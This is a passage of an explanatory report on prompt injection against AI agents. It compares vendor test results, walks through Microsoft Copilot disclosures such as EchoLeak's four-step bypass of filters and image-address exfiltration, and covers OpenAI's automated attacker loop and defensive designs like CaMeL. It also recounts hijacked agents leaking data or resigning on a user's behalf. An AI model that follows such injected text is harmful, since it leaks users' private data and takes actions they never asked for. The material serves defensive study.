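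The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks seems much smaller for Opus 5 than for the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, since Shade, an adaptive attacker, succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts in the coding test. But Shade succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios, whereas the fixed attacks in the benchmark had a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts. The two tests used different scenarios and numbers of attempts, so it's impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from adapting the attacks.

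### OpenAI's own tests rank the models differently

OpenAI mainly tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks succeeded 0.01% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, resisted 97.13% of the indirect attacks, so 2.87% succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

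GPT-Red and Gray Swan's benchmark rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-Red's indirect success rates as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. In the Gray Swan benchmark, Luna was the least resistant, with an attack success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts, and Sol was the most resistant. A company looking for the most resistant model would therefore choose Luna based on GPT-Red's results but Sol based on Gray Swan's.

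One possible reason is that OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, which may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack in particular. Ye and colleagues suspected the same kind of narrow learning in the models they used for their role-confusion experiments. OpenAI says it generated half the prompts for its jailbreak tests with an attacker it hadn't used in training, but it says nothing similar about the indirect injection test. GPT-6 Astra also improved on the Gray Swan attacks, which came from people, so its training did carry over to some unfamiliar attacks.

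Another OpenAI test shows how much the result depends on the scenario. The company gave agents a browsing task with no internet connection and left a simulated message board for them to find, containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. This amounts to an indirect prompt injection, although OpenAI classed it as a test of unwanted communication between agents. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of cases, compared with 3.77% for GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-6 Sol followed them in 11% and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so 52% isn't a typical rate either.

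### Newer models are not always more resistant

Measured attack success rates are clearly falling overall. In a browser test that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts without safeguards and 1.4% with the best safeguards then available. Eight months later, Opus 5 with auto mode had no failures, but the test used different scenarios, so the two results don't measure the size of the improvement. For the same reason, the 31.5% success rate against Opus 4.8 without safeguards on the newer test doesn't mean that it was four times weaker than Opus 4.5.

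On the same browser test, however, some newer models have done worse. According to VentureBeat, attacks succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against Claude Mythos Preview without safeguards. Anthropic reported 29.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. Turning on thinking raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser, but lowered it from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding. So an organisation can't assume that upgrading a model or turning on thinking will reduce its risk.

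Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that resistance improved for web pages and tool results but fell for text that users paste into the chat. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the model's differences from Opus 5.

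Pasted text is a difficult case because an email the user copies into the chat arrives with the user's role tag, whoever wrote it. A model that has learned to trust the user and distrust tool results may then treat a stranger's command as the user's. A browser test would never detect this, since none of its attacks are in text the user pastes.

Jailbreak resistance can also fall between versions. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found regressions in jailbreak resistance in the GPT-6.2 models it released in November 2026, so it changed how they respond to high-risk requests. This is another reason not to assume that a new version keeps the resistance of the old one, though it isn't evidence about prompt injection. None of the tests above included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so their rates could be higher or lower than those in the table.

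### The public email challenge

In another test, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to attack his assistant by email. The assistant ran on the agent software OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, and its prompt included instructions never to reveal credentials, run commands or change its own files because of an email's contents. Willison (2026) reported in June that about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts to make it leak a secret, and nobody had succeeded. The test cost $500 in model usage, and Google suspended the account because it received too many emails.

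By the rule of three, 6,000 failed attempts give an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate per attempt, lower than for any of Anthropic's tests. But this bound applies only to one assistant, one secret and the people who happened to take part. They made an average of three attempts each, whereas Shade had 200 per scenario. The challenge also covered only one scenario, and the rule of three can't give a useful bound on the success rate across scenarios from a sample of one.

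The same model did far worse in the February test on graphical interfaces, where attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on. The email assistant may have been easier to defend because it handled plain text and had a short list of forbidden actions. The attackers in the challenge were probably also less skilled on average. Nobody could have predicted one result from the other.

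Willison concluded that the way developers now train models makes these attacks much harder, which matched his own experience. He still advised against deploying any system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. Both conclusions seem right. The challenge provides good evidence that casual attackers will struggle against a well-prompted model, but weak evidence about attackers prepared to spend weeks on it.

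### Has browser injection been solved?

Some people read the Opus 5 results as a breakthrough. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited the lack of successful attacks across 129 scenarios, while noting that this holds only with auto mode on. Results from other models strengthen the case for this reading. Anthropic tested four models in the browser with auto mode on, three of them both with and without thinking. Only two of about 9,000 attempts succeeded across these seven runs, even though some of the models were compromised nearly a third of the time without safeguards.

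The security expert Bruce Schneier drew a more limited conclusion in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). He wrote that preventing the attack is "impossible in the general case" but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader objected that the paper Schneier linked to as proof is about jailbreaks, and that models with a different architecture might not have the problem. The objection is fair because none of the theorems discussed above rules out every possible defence.

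Schneier's second point fits the evidence better than The Decoder's headline does. All seven runs used the same 129 scenarios, so they show that auto mode stops those attacks very reliably, whichever model is behind it, but not how it would do on new scenarios or against attackers who have studied auto mode. For earlier models, Anthropic also published results from a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders to attack the latest model directly. It was still setting up the Opus 5 bounty when it released the system card. A bounty that included auto mode and ran for months without a successful attack would be much better evidence that browser injection is close to solved.

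## Why is one fix so often followed by another flaw?

Most fixes for prompt injection stop a reported attack without removing what made it possible. Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, so vendors either change the software around the model or train it to resist more attacks. How soon the next flaw turns up depends a lot on what they change.

### What a patch can change

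The weakest kind of fix blocks the wording or format of the reported attack. In February 2025, the security company Zenity told Microsoft that it had hijacked a customer-service agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. One hostile email made the agent reply with a whole file of customer data, and another made it send dozens of records from a connected sales database. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within about two months. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* confirms that the original emails stopped working, but its tests suggest that Microsoft had mainly taught an input screen to recognise them, so a reworded email may still work. Zenity compares this to adding one malware sample to a deny list.

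A vendor can also close a route by which data leaves. Many leaks have used images. The injected text tells the model to include an image in its answer and to put private data in the image's web address. The user's browser then requests the image automatically, and the attacker reads the data from the request. After Johann Rehberger reported such a flaw, Microsoft blocked the route with a deterministic control, as it explains in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025). If the software never loads images from outside addresses, the wording of the injection makes no difference. This stops the whole class of attack that uses that route, but other routes remain. Microsoft lists several, including links that the user clicks and tools that publish text. If an attacker can see whether an agent called a tool, even that can leak one bit of information.

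Some flaws are ordinary bugs in the software that connects the model to its tools. Fixing one can remove a class of attack completely, because normal programming rules apply to that software.

A developer can retrain the model on attacks that worked. Unlike a list of blocked phrases, this may help against similar attacks that nobody has tried yet. But retraining only lowers the success rate, and the size of the drop is hard to predict for unfamiliar attacks.

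### One product line, many disclosures

Microsoft's Copilot assistants and agent-building tools have had all of these fixes except, as far as the disclosures show, retraining. The "CVE" numbers in this table are identifiers from a public catalogue of software flaws.

| Flaw | Fixed | How the attacker's text got in | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio agent (Zenity's report) | April 2025 | Email to the agent | Get customer records by email |
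| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | May 2025 | Email to an employee | Get company data through an image address |
| Copilot Studio, CVE-2026-21520 | By April 2026 | SharePoint form | Get data by email |
| Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-25592 and CVE-2026-26030 | By May 2026 | Prompt injection into the agent | Run code on the machine hosting the agent |
| SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824 | By June 2026 | Link to a Microsoft page | Get company data through an image address |
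| CoSnitch, CVE-2026-24301 | August 2026 | Link to a Copilot page | Get data from connected apps |

EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats to answer questions. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how his team got past four safeguards in turn:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions read as if they were meant for the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's input screen lets them through. The email repeats them under headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, which makes Copilot likely to retrieve it when the employee asks about one of those topics.
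2. The instructions tell Copilot to put the most sensitive information it has into an image address. They also tell the "recipient" never to refer to the email, for compliance reasons, so Copilot doesn't list it as a source.
3. Microsoft's software removes outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them. Ravia's team used a less common notation that browsers display just the same.
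4. The browser loads images only from a list of approved sites. One of these, a Microsoft Teams address, would fetch any other web address on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker.

The employee didn't have to click anything. Ravia's team reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database lists it at 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes.

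A year later, the attack described in Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) followed almost the same pattern. It began with a link to a genuine Microsoft page with a search query built into the address. When the victim clicked it, Copilot treated the query as instructions, searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft's software neutralised images in Copilot's answers only after Copilot had finished writing, by which time the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, an approved site whose image search fetches outside addresses.

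The list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. In July 2025, Microsoft wrote that for each report it receives, it also looks for variants and protects against the general class. SearchLeak shows how difficult that is, even for a route that ordinary software can block completely. Microsoft would have to check every site on the list for any feature that fetches outside addresses, and check each site again whenever it changes.

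Varonis had already used the same entry point, a link containing a prompt, in its Reprompt attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Its researchers were surprised that the technique still worked on the business product, which is supposed to have stricter safeguards.

The second Copilot Studio flaw, CVE-2026-21520, closely resembles the one Zenity had reported about a year earlier. According to Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, text in a SharePoint form overrode the agent's instructions, and the data left through a connected email tool. The main difference is that the text in the earlier attack arrived by email. Blocking outside images would have stopped neither attack, because both used a tool that the agent was allowed to use. Adversa AI adds that the security controls detected the leak but didn't stop it.

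MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-21520*, lists the flaw under "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command". An English sentence in a form has no special elements to neutralise, so the kind of fix this category implies isn't available.

### Semantic Kernel

The two flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, are different because most of the fault was in ordinary code. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated the first with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with "Paris" as the city, and the tool inserted that word into a line of Python code and ran the line. An attacker who could influence the model's input could make the model pass a "city" containing a quotation mark followed by the attacker's own code, which the tool would run. This is the same kind of flaw as SQL injection, except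 that the attacker's input reaches the tool through a model.

The framework's developers had foreseen the danger and written a list of forbidden names, such as the Python commands for opening files. They had also removed Python's built-in functions from the environment where the line ran. The researchers got around both measures by using names that weren't on the list and reaching the functions they needed indirectly. The fix mostly reverses the approach by accepting only listed kinds of operation, such as comparisons and arithmetic. The tool now rejects anything the developers overlooked, so an attacker would have to find a permitted operation that is itself dangerous.

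The second flaw arose because someone had accidentally labelled a helper function as a tool the model could call. The function copies files from Semantic Kernel's sandbox, an isolated cloud environment for running code, to the machine hosting the agent. An injection could therefore make the agent write a malicious script in the sandbox and copy it into the folder of programs that Windows runs when a user signs in. Microsoft removed the label, so an injection can no longer make the model call the function. It also added a check on where developers' own code may save files.

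Neither fix makes the model better at resisting prompt injection. An attacker may still be able to make the hotel agent recommend the wrong hotel, but can't use these bugs to take over the machine. Microsoft concludes that the flaws aren't bugs in the model, and that developers should treat every value the model can influence as if the attacker had written it. That seems right for these two cases, but it is less helpful for the Copilot Studio flaws, where the tool was meant to send emails.

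### Do the flaws share a cause?

All of these attacks begin with a model acting on text from an attacker, and none of the published fixes changes that. The later steps vary. EchoLeak and SearchLeak share nearly the whole attack chain, the two Copilot Studio flaws share both the weakness and the route by which data leaves, and the Semantic Kernel flaws each needed a separate programming error.

The pattern extends beyond Microsoft. Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. ShadowLeak, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, used hidden text in an email to make ChatGPT's research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it out in a web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might see no trace of it on its network.

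A run of disclosures doesn't prove that each fix failed, though. The products in the table have different code, and a well-known flaw draws more researchers to look for others. The disclosures also overlap. Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, half a year before publishing SearchLeak, and Microsoft released the CoSnitch fix on 18 August 2026, according to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*. The best evidence that a fix was too narrow is that the same technique worked again, as it did with the link containing a prompt and the approved site that fetches other addresses.

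CoSnitch also shows how a new feature can make an old weakness worse. Copilot Personal can remember a user's preferences between conversations. United Nations University explains that when a user asked for a summary of a web page, hidden text on the page could write the attacker's instructions into this memory. The instructions remained there even after the user changed passwords or switched devices. Before Copilot had a memory, such an injection would have ended with the conversation.

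### OpenAI's training loop for Atlas

Vendors can also look for the next attack before anyone reports it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for its Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type on web pages for the user.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to act as the attacker. The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the injection several times before submitting a final version. Training rewards the versions that succeed. OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent to ignore the successful attacks, focusing on those that currently work against it, and the attacker starts looking for injections that work on the new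 version.

In one example, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox telling the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. In December 2025, OpenAI released an update with a retrained agent after the loop found a new class of attacks. OpenAI also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, and it can feed the loop techniques it sees real attackers using.

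OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning. But the announcement gives no success rates from before and after the update, so it doesn't show how much the retraining helped.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a later version in which the attacker and several defending models train at the same time. GPT-Red, the attacker covered in the previous section, earns a reward when an injection works, and a defender earns one when it resists and still finishes the user's task. GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the Gray Swan competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. After practising on a simulation, it also got an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

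### More attacks, weaker defence

A loop like this depends on the variety of attacks it finds. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) found that a larger collection of successful attacks can produce a weaker defence. They ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

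He and colleagues then retrained each model on each collection in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for completing the user's task without doing what the attacker wanted. Supervised training taught the agent to copy the actions it had taken when there was no attack. They tested the retrained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three attacks not used in training. Two of the attacks were adaptive, with about 250 tries per task. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack did best, with the number of hijacked tasks in brackets.

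| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large. Even that gap, 19 versus 11 of 40 tasks, falls just short of statistical significance in a simple comparison. The other three gaps are only one or two tasks. On Llama, the two collections were almost the same size (1,671 and 1,783 attacks), so those rows hardly test whether more attacks help.

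The larger collection gave less protection than the smaller one in that case, but it would be wrong to conclude that retraining made the agents worse than they had been. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. Even the weakest retrained agent resisted on 21 of them.

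He and colleagues think repetition is part of the reason. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by reusing the trick on other tasks. Both programs have measures to encourage variety, but these assess wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their program satisfied its variety measures by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

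To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, and grouped the descriptions into strategies. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of nine stages, so the thousands of later attacks added little that was relevant to the unseen ones. When the researchers rewarded their own attack program, PIPETTE, for finding new strategies, its score reached about 0.60. Adaptive attacks succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against agents trained with the full PIPETTE method. PIPETTE also retrains the agent differently, so the variety of attacks probably explains only part of this resistance.

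The result may not fully apply to OpenAI's training loop. RL-Hammer and PISmith attacked a model that never changed, so an old trick kept working. GPT-Red's opponents learn during training, which makes a repeated trick less and less rewarding. Still, OpenAI wrote in earlier work on red-teaming that automated attackers often repeat known strategies. When a vendor says it trained an agent on thousands of successful attacks, the number of distinct techniques is more informative than the total.

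Retraining can also make an agent less useful. After supervised training on either collection, the Llama agent completed about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. Its hijack rate may therefore be low partly because it completes fewer tasks of any kind.

### Does the cycle converge?

The evidence for progress is that measured attack success rates have fallen. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on its hardest test of direct injections as its best model from four months earlier. If that pace continued, failures would fall by a factor of more than 200 in a year. One class of direct injections succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rates for indirect injections in the previous section have mostly fallen too. OpenAI also found no loss of general ability, so its models don't seem to have become safer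 by refusing more work.

However, these figures come from tests with a fixed set of tools and scenarios, while products keep gaining new ones. Examples include Copilot's memory and AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft tool for prototyping agents, in which Microsoft (2026) reported an attack chain that starts from untrusted web content. OpenAI writes in its report on GPT-Red that further training keeps turning up new threats that can break existing models. Cross reports that OpenAI's testers have since found injections that copy themselves into an agent's emails and files, though only in simulations.

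Both sides can be right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a product has 100 exploitable weaknesses. Each round of fixes removes half of those that remain, and each new release adds 10. The total falls from 100 to 60, then 40, 30 and 25, which looks like steady progress towards zero. But it levels off at 20, because at that point each round removes exactly as many as the next release adds. In general, if each round removes a fraction $f$ and each release adds $n$, the total settles at

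$$\frac{n}{f}$$

Faster fixing lowers this level, but the level reaches zero only if new releases stop adding weaknesses. Nobody has measured $n$ or $f$ for a real product. The large falls so far fit either a decline to zero or a decline that levels off above it. The Copilot disclosures suggest that $n$ is well above zero. OpenAI doesn't expect its cycle to end in a complete solution.

### The precedent of memory-safety bugs

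Security engineers have been through a similar cycle with buffer overflows. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input, such as a name. If the program doesn't check the input's length, a long input spills into neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker can then send an input that contains code and replaces that address with the code's location. Pant and colleagues compare buffer overflows to prompt injection because in both cases a machine treats data as instructions.

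They trace buffer overflows to the 1970s and estimate that it took about three decades of layered defences to contain them. StackGuard, from 1998, places a check value next to the stored address and stops the program if the value has changed. Hardware support from 2003 lets a computer mark memory that holds data so that it can't run as code. Attackers responded by stringing together pieces of code already in the program. Randomising where programs sit in memory makes those pieces harder to find, and later checks restrict which parts of a program can jump to which others. Each layer blocked some methods of attack, and attackers moved on to the rest. Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust prevent buffer overflows altogether in code written in them.

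Microsoft uses the same comparison for its own strategy. It accepts that some injections will get through and tries to stop them from causing harm, much as the older defences kept overflow bugs from becoming usable attacks. Ravia makes the narrower point that engineers could design a check like StackGuard's only after singling out one type of overflow. He argues for the same precision with prompt injection and proposes a separate category for cases where outside text makes a model use private data.

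The three decades are a poor forecast for prompt injection, since they come from a single precedent and the conditions differ. Vendors can now deliver many fixes much faster. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, although developers using Semantic Kernel still had to upgrade. On the other hand, buffer overflows had a solution well before the cycle ended. Java came out in the mid-1990s, before StackGuard, and much of the delay was due to the huge amount of older code in unsafe languages. Prompt injection has no equivalent of Java yet, at least for the model itself.

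## Which parts of the risk can be removed by design?

Design can remove harms that depend on a particular action, such as emailing a file to a stranger or paying an unknown account. The designer assumes that an attacker can make the model attempt any action, and uses deterministic controls to limit what the model can do rather than trying to block every injection. David C advises treating the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

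Software that checks every action an agent takes can exactly enforce a rule about listed actions, as the theorem on monitors showed. It is harder to find rules that stop the harm and still let the agent do its job.

### The lethal trifecta

The best-known rule of this kind comes from Willison, who warns that an agent can leak data if it has a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A single connector for GitHub, a site where developers share code, combined all three. An attacker could post instructions in a public bug report, and an agent that read the report could copy material from the user's private projects into a public code proposal.

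Stealing data through prompt injection requires an agent that can read private data, read outside text, and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the theft. Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest to remove, because an agent that can't read private data or outside text is much less useful.

Even a narrow channel can leak private data, though. Claude's tool for opening web pages accepted only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited the links on opened pages. Paul's site told Claude to find the user's profile by following alphabetical links, one letter at a time. Each click among 26 links can reveal one letter, or up to $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits, so a ten-letter name takes ten clicks. Paul extracted the user's name, home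 city and employer. The software had enforced its rule correctly, so Anthropic changed the rule to stop the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

Even with all outgoing data blocked, an injection could make the agent delete emails or give the user a false summary. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore extends the third property to include changing anything, as well as communicating externally. It allows an agent at most two of the three properties in one session unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. An email assistant could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, working without private data, or sending messages only to trusted recipients. Meta acknowledges that an agent that follows the rule can still give misleading answers.

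### How CaMeL works

Both rules apply to the agent as a whole. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, applies rules to individual pieces of data instead.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a design with two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. It stores its answers in named variables, which the privileged model can use without seeing what they contain.

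Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says his address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The plan then runs as intended but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the steps:

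1. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. The answer must have a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Values derived from other values inherit their labels.
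5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If Bob's address came from the notes and isn't on a trusted list, the interpreter asks the user before sending.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out how labels combine in systems of this type. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If $z$ comes from $x$ and $y$, only people who may read both sources may read it:

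$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy may read one document, and Ben, Cy and Di may read another. A summary of both can go to Ben and Cy. The software blocks it from being sent to Ana, even if an injection has made the quarantined model name her as a recipient.

CaMeL guarantees that an injection can't add a step to the plan or make a tool call that breaks the policy, however the attacker words it. This guarantee assumes that the labels and policies are correct and that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. It doesn't cover an email that the user pastes into the request, because CaMeL treats the whole request as trusted.

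The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found cases where CaMeL's labels failed to follow the data. For example, inserting an untrusted value into longer text could make it count as trusted. Programmers can fix such bugs, but CaMeL has no proof that its interpreter enforces the policies correctly. Garby and colleagues built a system that has such a proof, checked by computer.

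### What the guarantee costs

Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with Randori, an agent built on their own system. The table leaves out attacked runs that CaMeL didn't finish.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
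| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Turning on CaMeL's checks reduced the number of tasks it completed by almost half and stopped only a handful of attacks, because separating the two models had already stopped most of them. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, a normal plan for the user's task wouldn't include the action the attacker needed. The benchmark used fixed attacks, but an adaptive attacker would concentrate on the other 47 combinations, where the plan already includes a suitable action, so the checks are probably more useful than they appear here.

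Other tests also found that such systems substantially reduce task completion. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss at up to 30% on AgentDojo. *AutoDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark, found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of five models.

Later systems recover some of this loss. Randori's planning model can mark untrusted data as acceptable for a specific action, but it must do so before the agent sees any real data. It also tests the plan on artificial data, so it can correct mistakes without touching a real account. Randori completed 31 tasks with MiMo-v2.5, and 26 when the planning model could not mark data as acceptable.

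Better policies help too. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the rules from FIDES, the Microsoft system introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), and 62.5% under a policy based on where the data came from. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under both. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written company policies into checks on tool calls, reports a loss of only 8.3 percentage points. Repeating the user's request after each tool result sacrifices almost nothing, but attacks still succeeded 31.9% of the time in the same test.

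Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons exaggerate how much label tracking limits agents, because many real agents without it have to ask the user before every consequential action. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action. The argument is convincing for a company that already requires approvals, but a company that would otherwise let its agent run unsupervised still loses some tasks.

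### Agents that click instead of calling named tools

CaMeL's policies work best when each tool has a clear meaning, such as "send email". But a computer-use agent mostly clicks on parts of a screen, and the same kind of click can close a window or open a malicious site. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design by having the planner write branches for every situation it expects, such as a cookie notice. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

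An attacker can still influence which branch of its plan the agent takes. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement can make the agent click through to the attacker's site without giving it any new instruction. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested 74 such attacks. The attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against the adapted CaMeL, which ran without data policies, and 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent, so fixing the plan in advance gave almost no protection against them.

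The researchers' defence, COBRA, also limits in advance which values and destinations each branch may use. In their test, this reduced the attack success rate to zero and kept 97% of ordinary task performance. They designed the test themselves, so an attacker who has studied COBRA might still find branches whose limits are too loose.

### Design patterns and the privilege rule

Some applications can use a simpler design than CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that protect an agent by making it less flexible. The CV-screening design described earlier uses one of them, map-reduce.

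| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong listed action, if the injection is in the user's request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted content | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
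| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads untrusted content | Put a false value in a variable |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before reading untrusted content, as in CaMeL | Put a false value in a permitted action |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

The protection depends on how much the permitted tools can do. Suppose a file-organising agent commits to using only search and move commands. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive. A plan that names the files or folders in advance would be safer than one that names only the commands.

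To decide which tools to allow, David C recommends a rule that came from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". A stranger can't delete messages from a user's mailbox, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to delete them either. If the model reads text from several people, it should keep only the privileges that all of them have.

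This addresses the confused deputy problem. FIDES applies a version of the rule automatically. Its planner can read untrusted text, but it can then no longer take actions that the policy reserves for trusted contexts. *SPA* (2026) carries labels over between requests, so text saved during one request can't regain privileges in a later one.

The rule can be too strict for useful work. Under it, a model that has read a supplier's invoice shouldn't be able to make payments from the customer's account, because the supplier has no right to make them. To pay the invoice automatically, the designer has to let a few values from it reach a payment tool under fixed conditions.

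### An email assistant that pays an invoice

Suppose a user tells an email assistant, "Find this month's invoice from Harbour Print and pay it." An ordinary agent both reads the mailbox and calls the payment tool, so an instruction hidden in any email it opens could make it redirect the payment or forward the mailbox.

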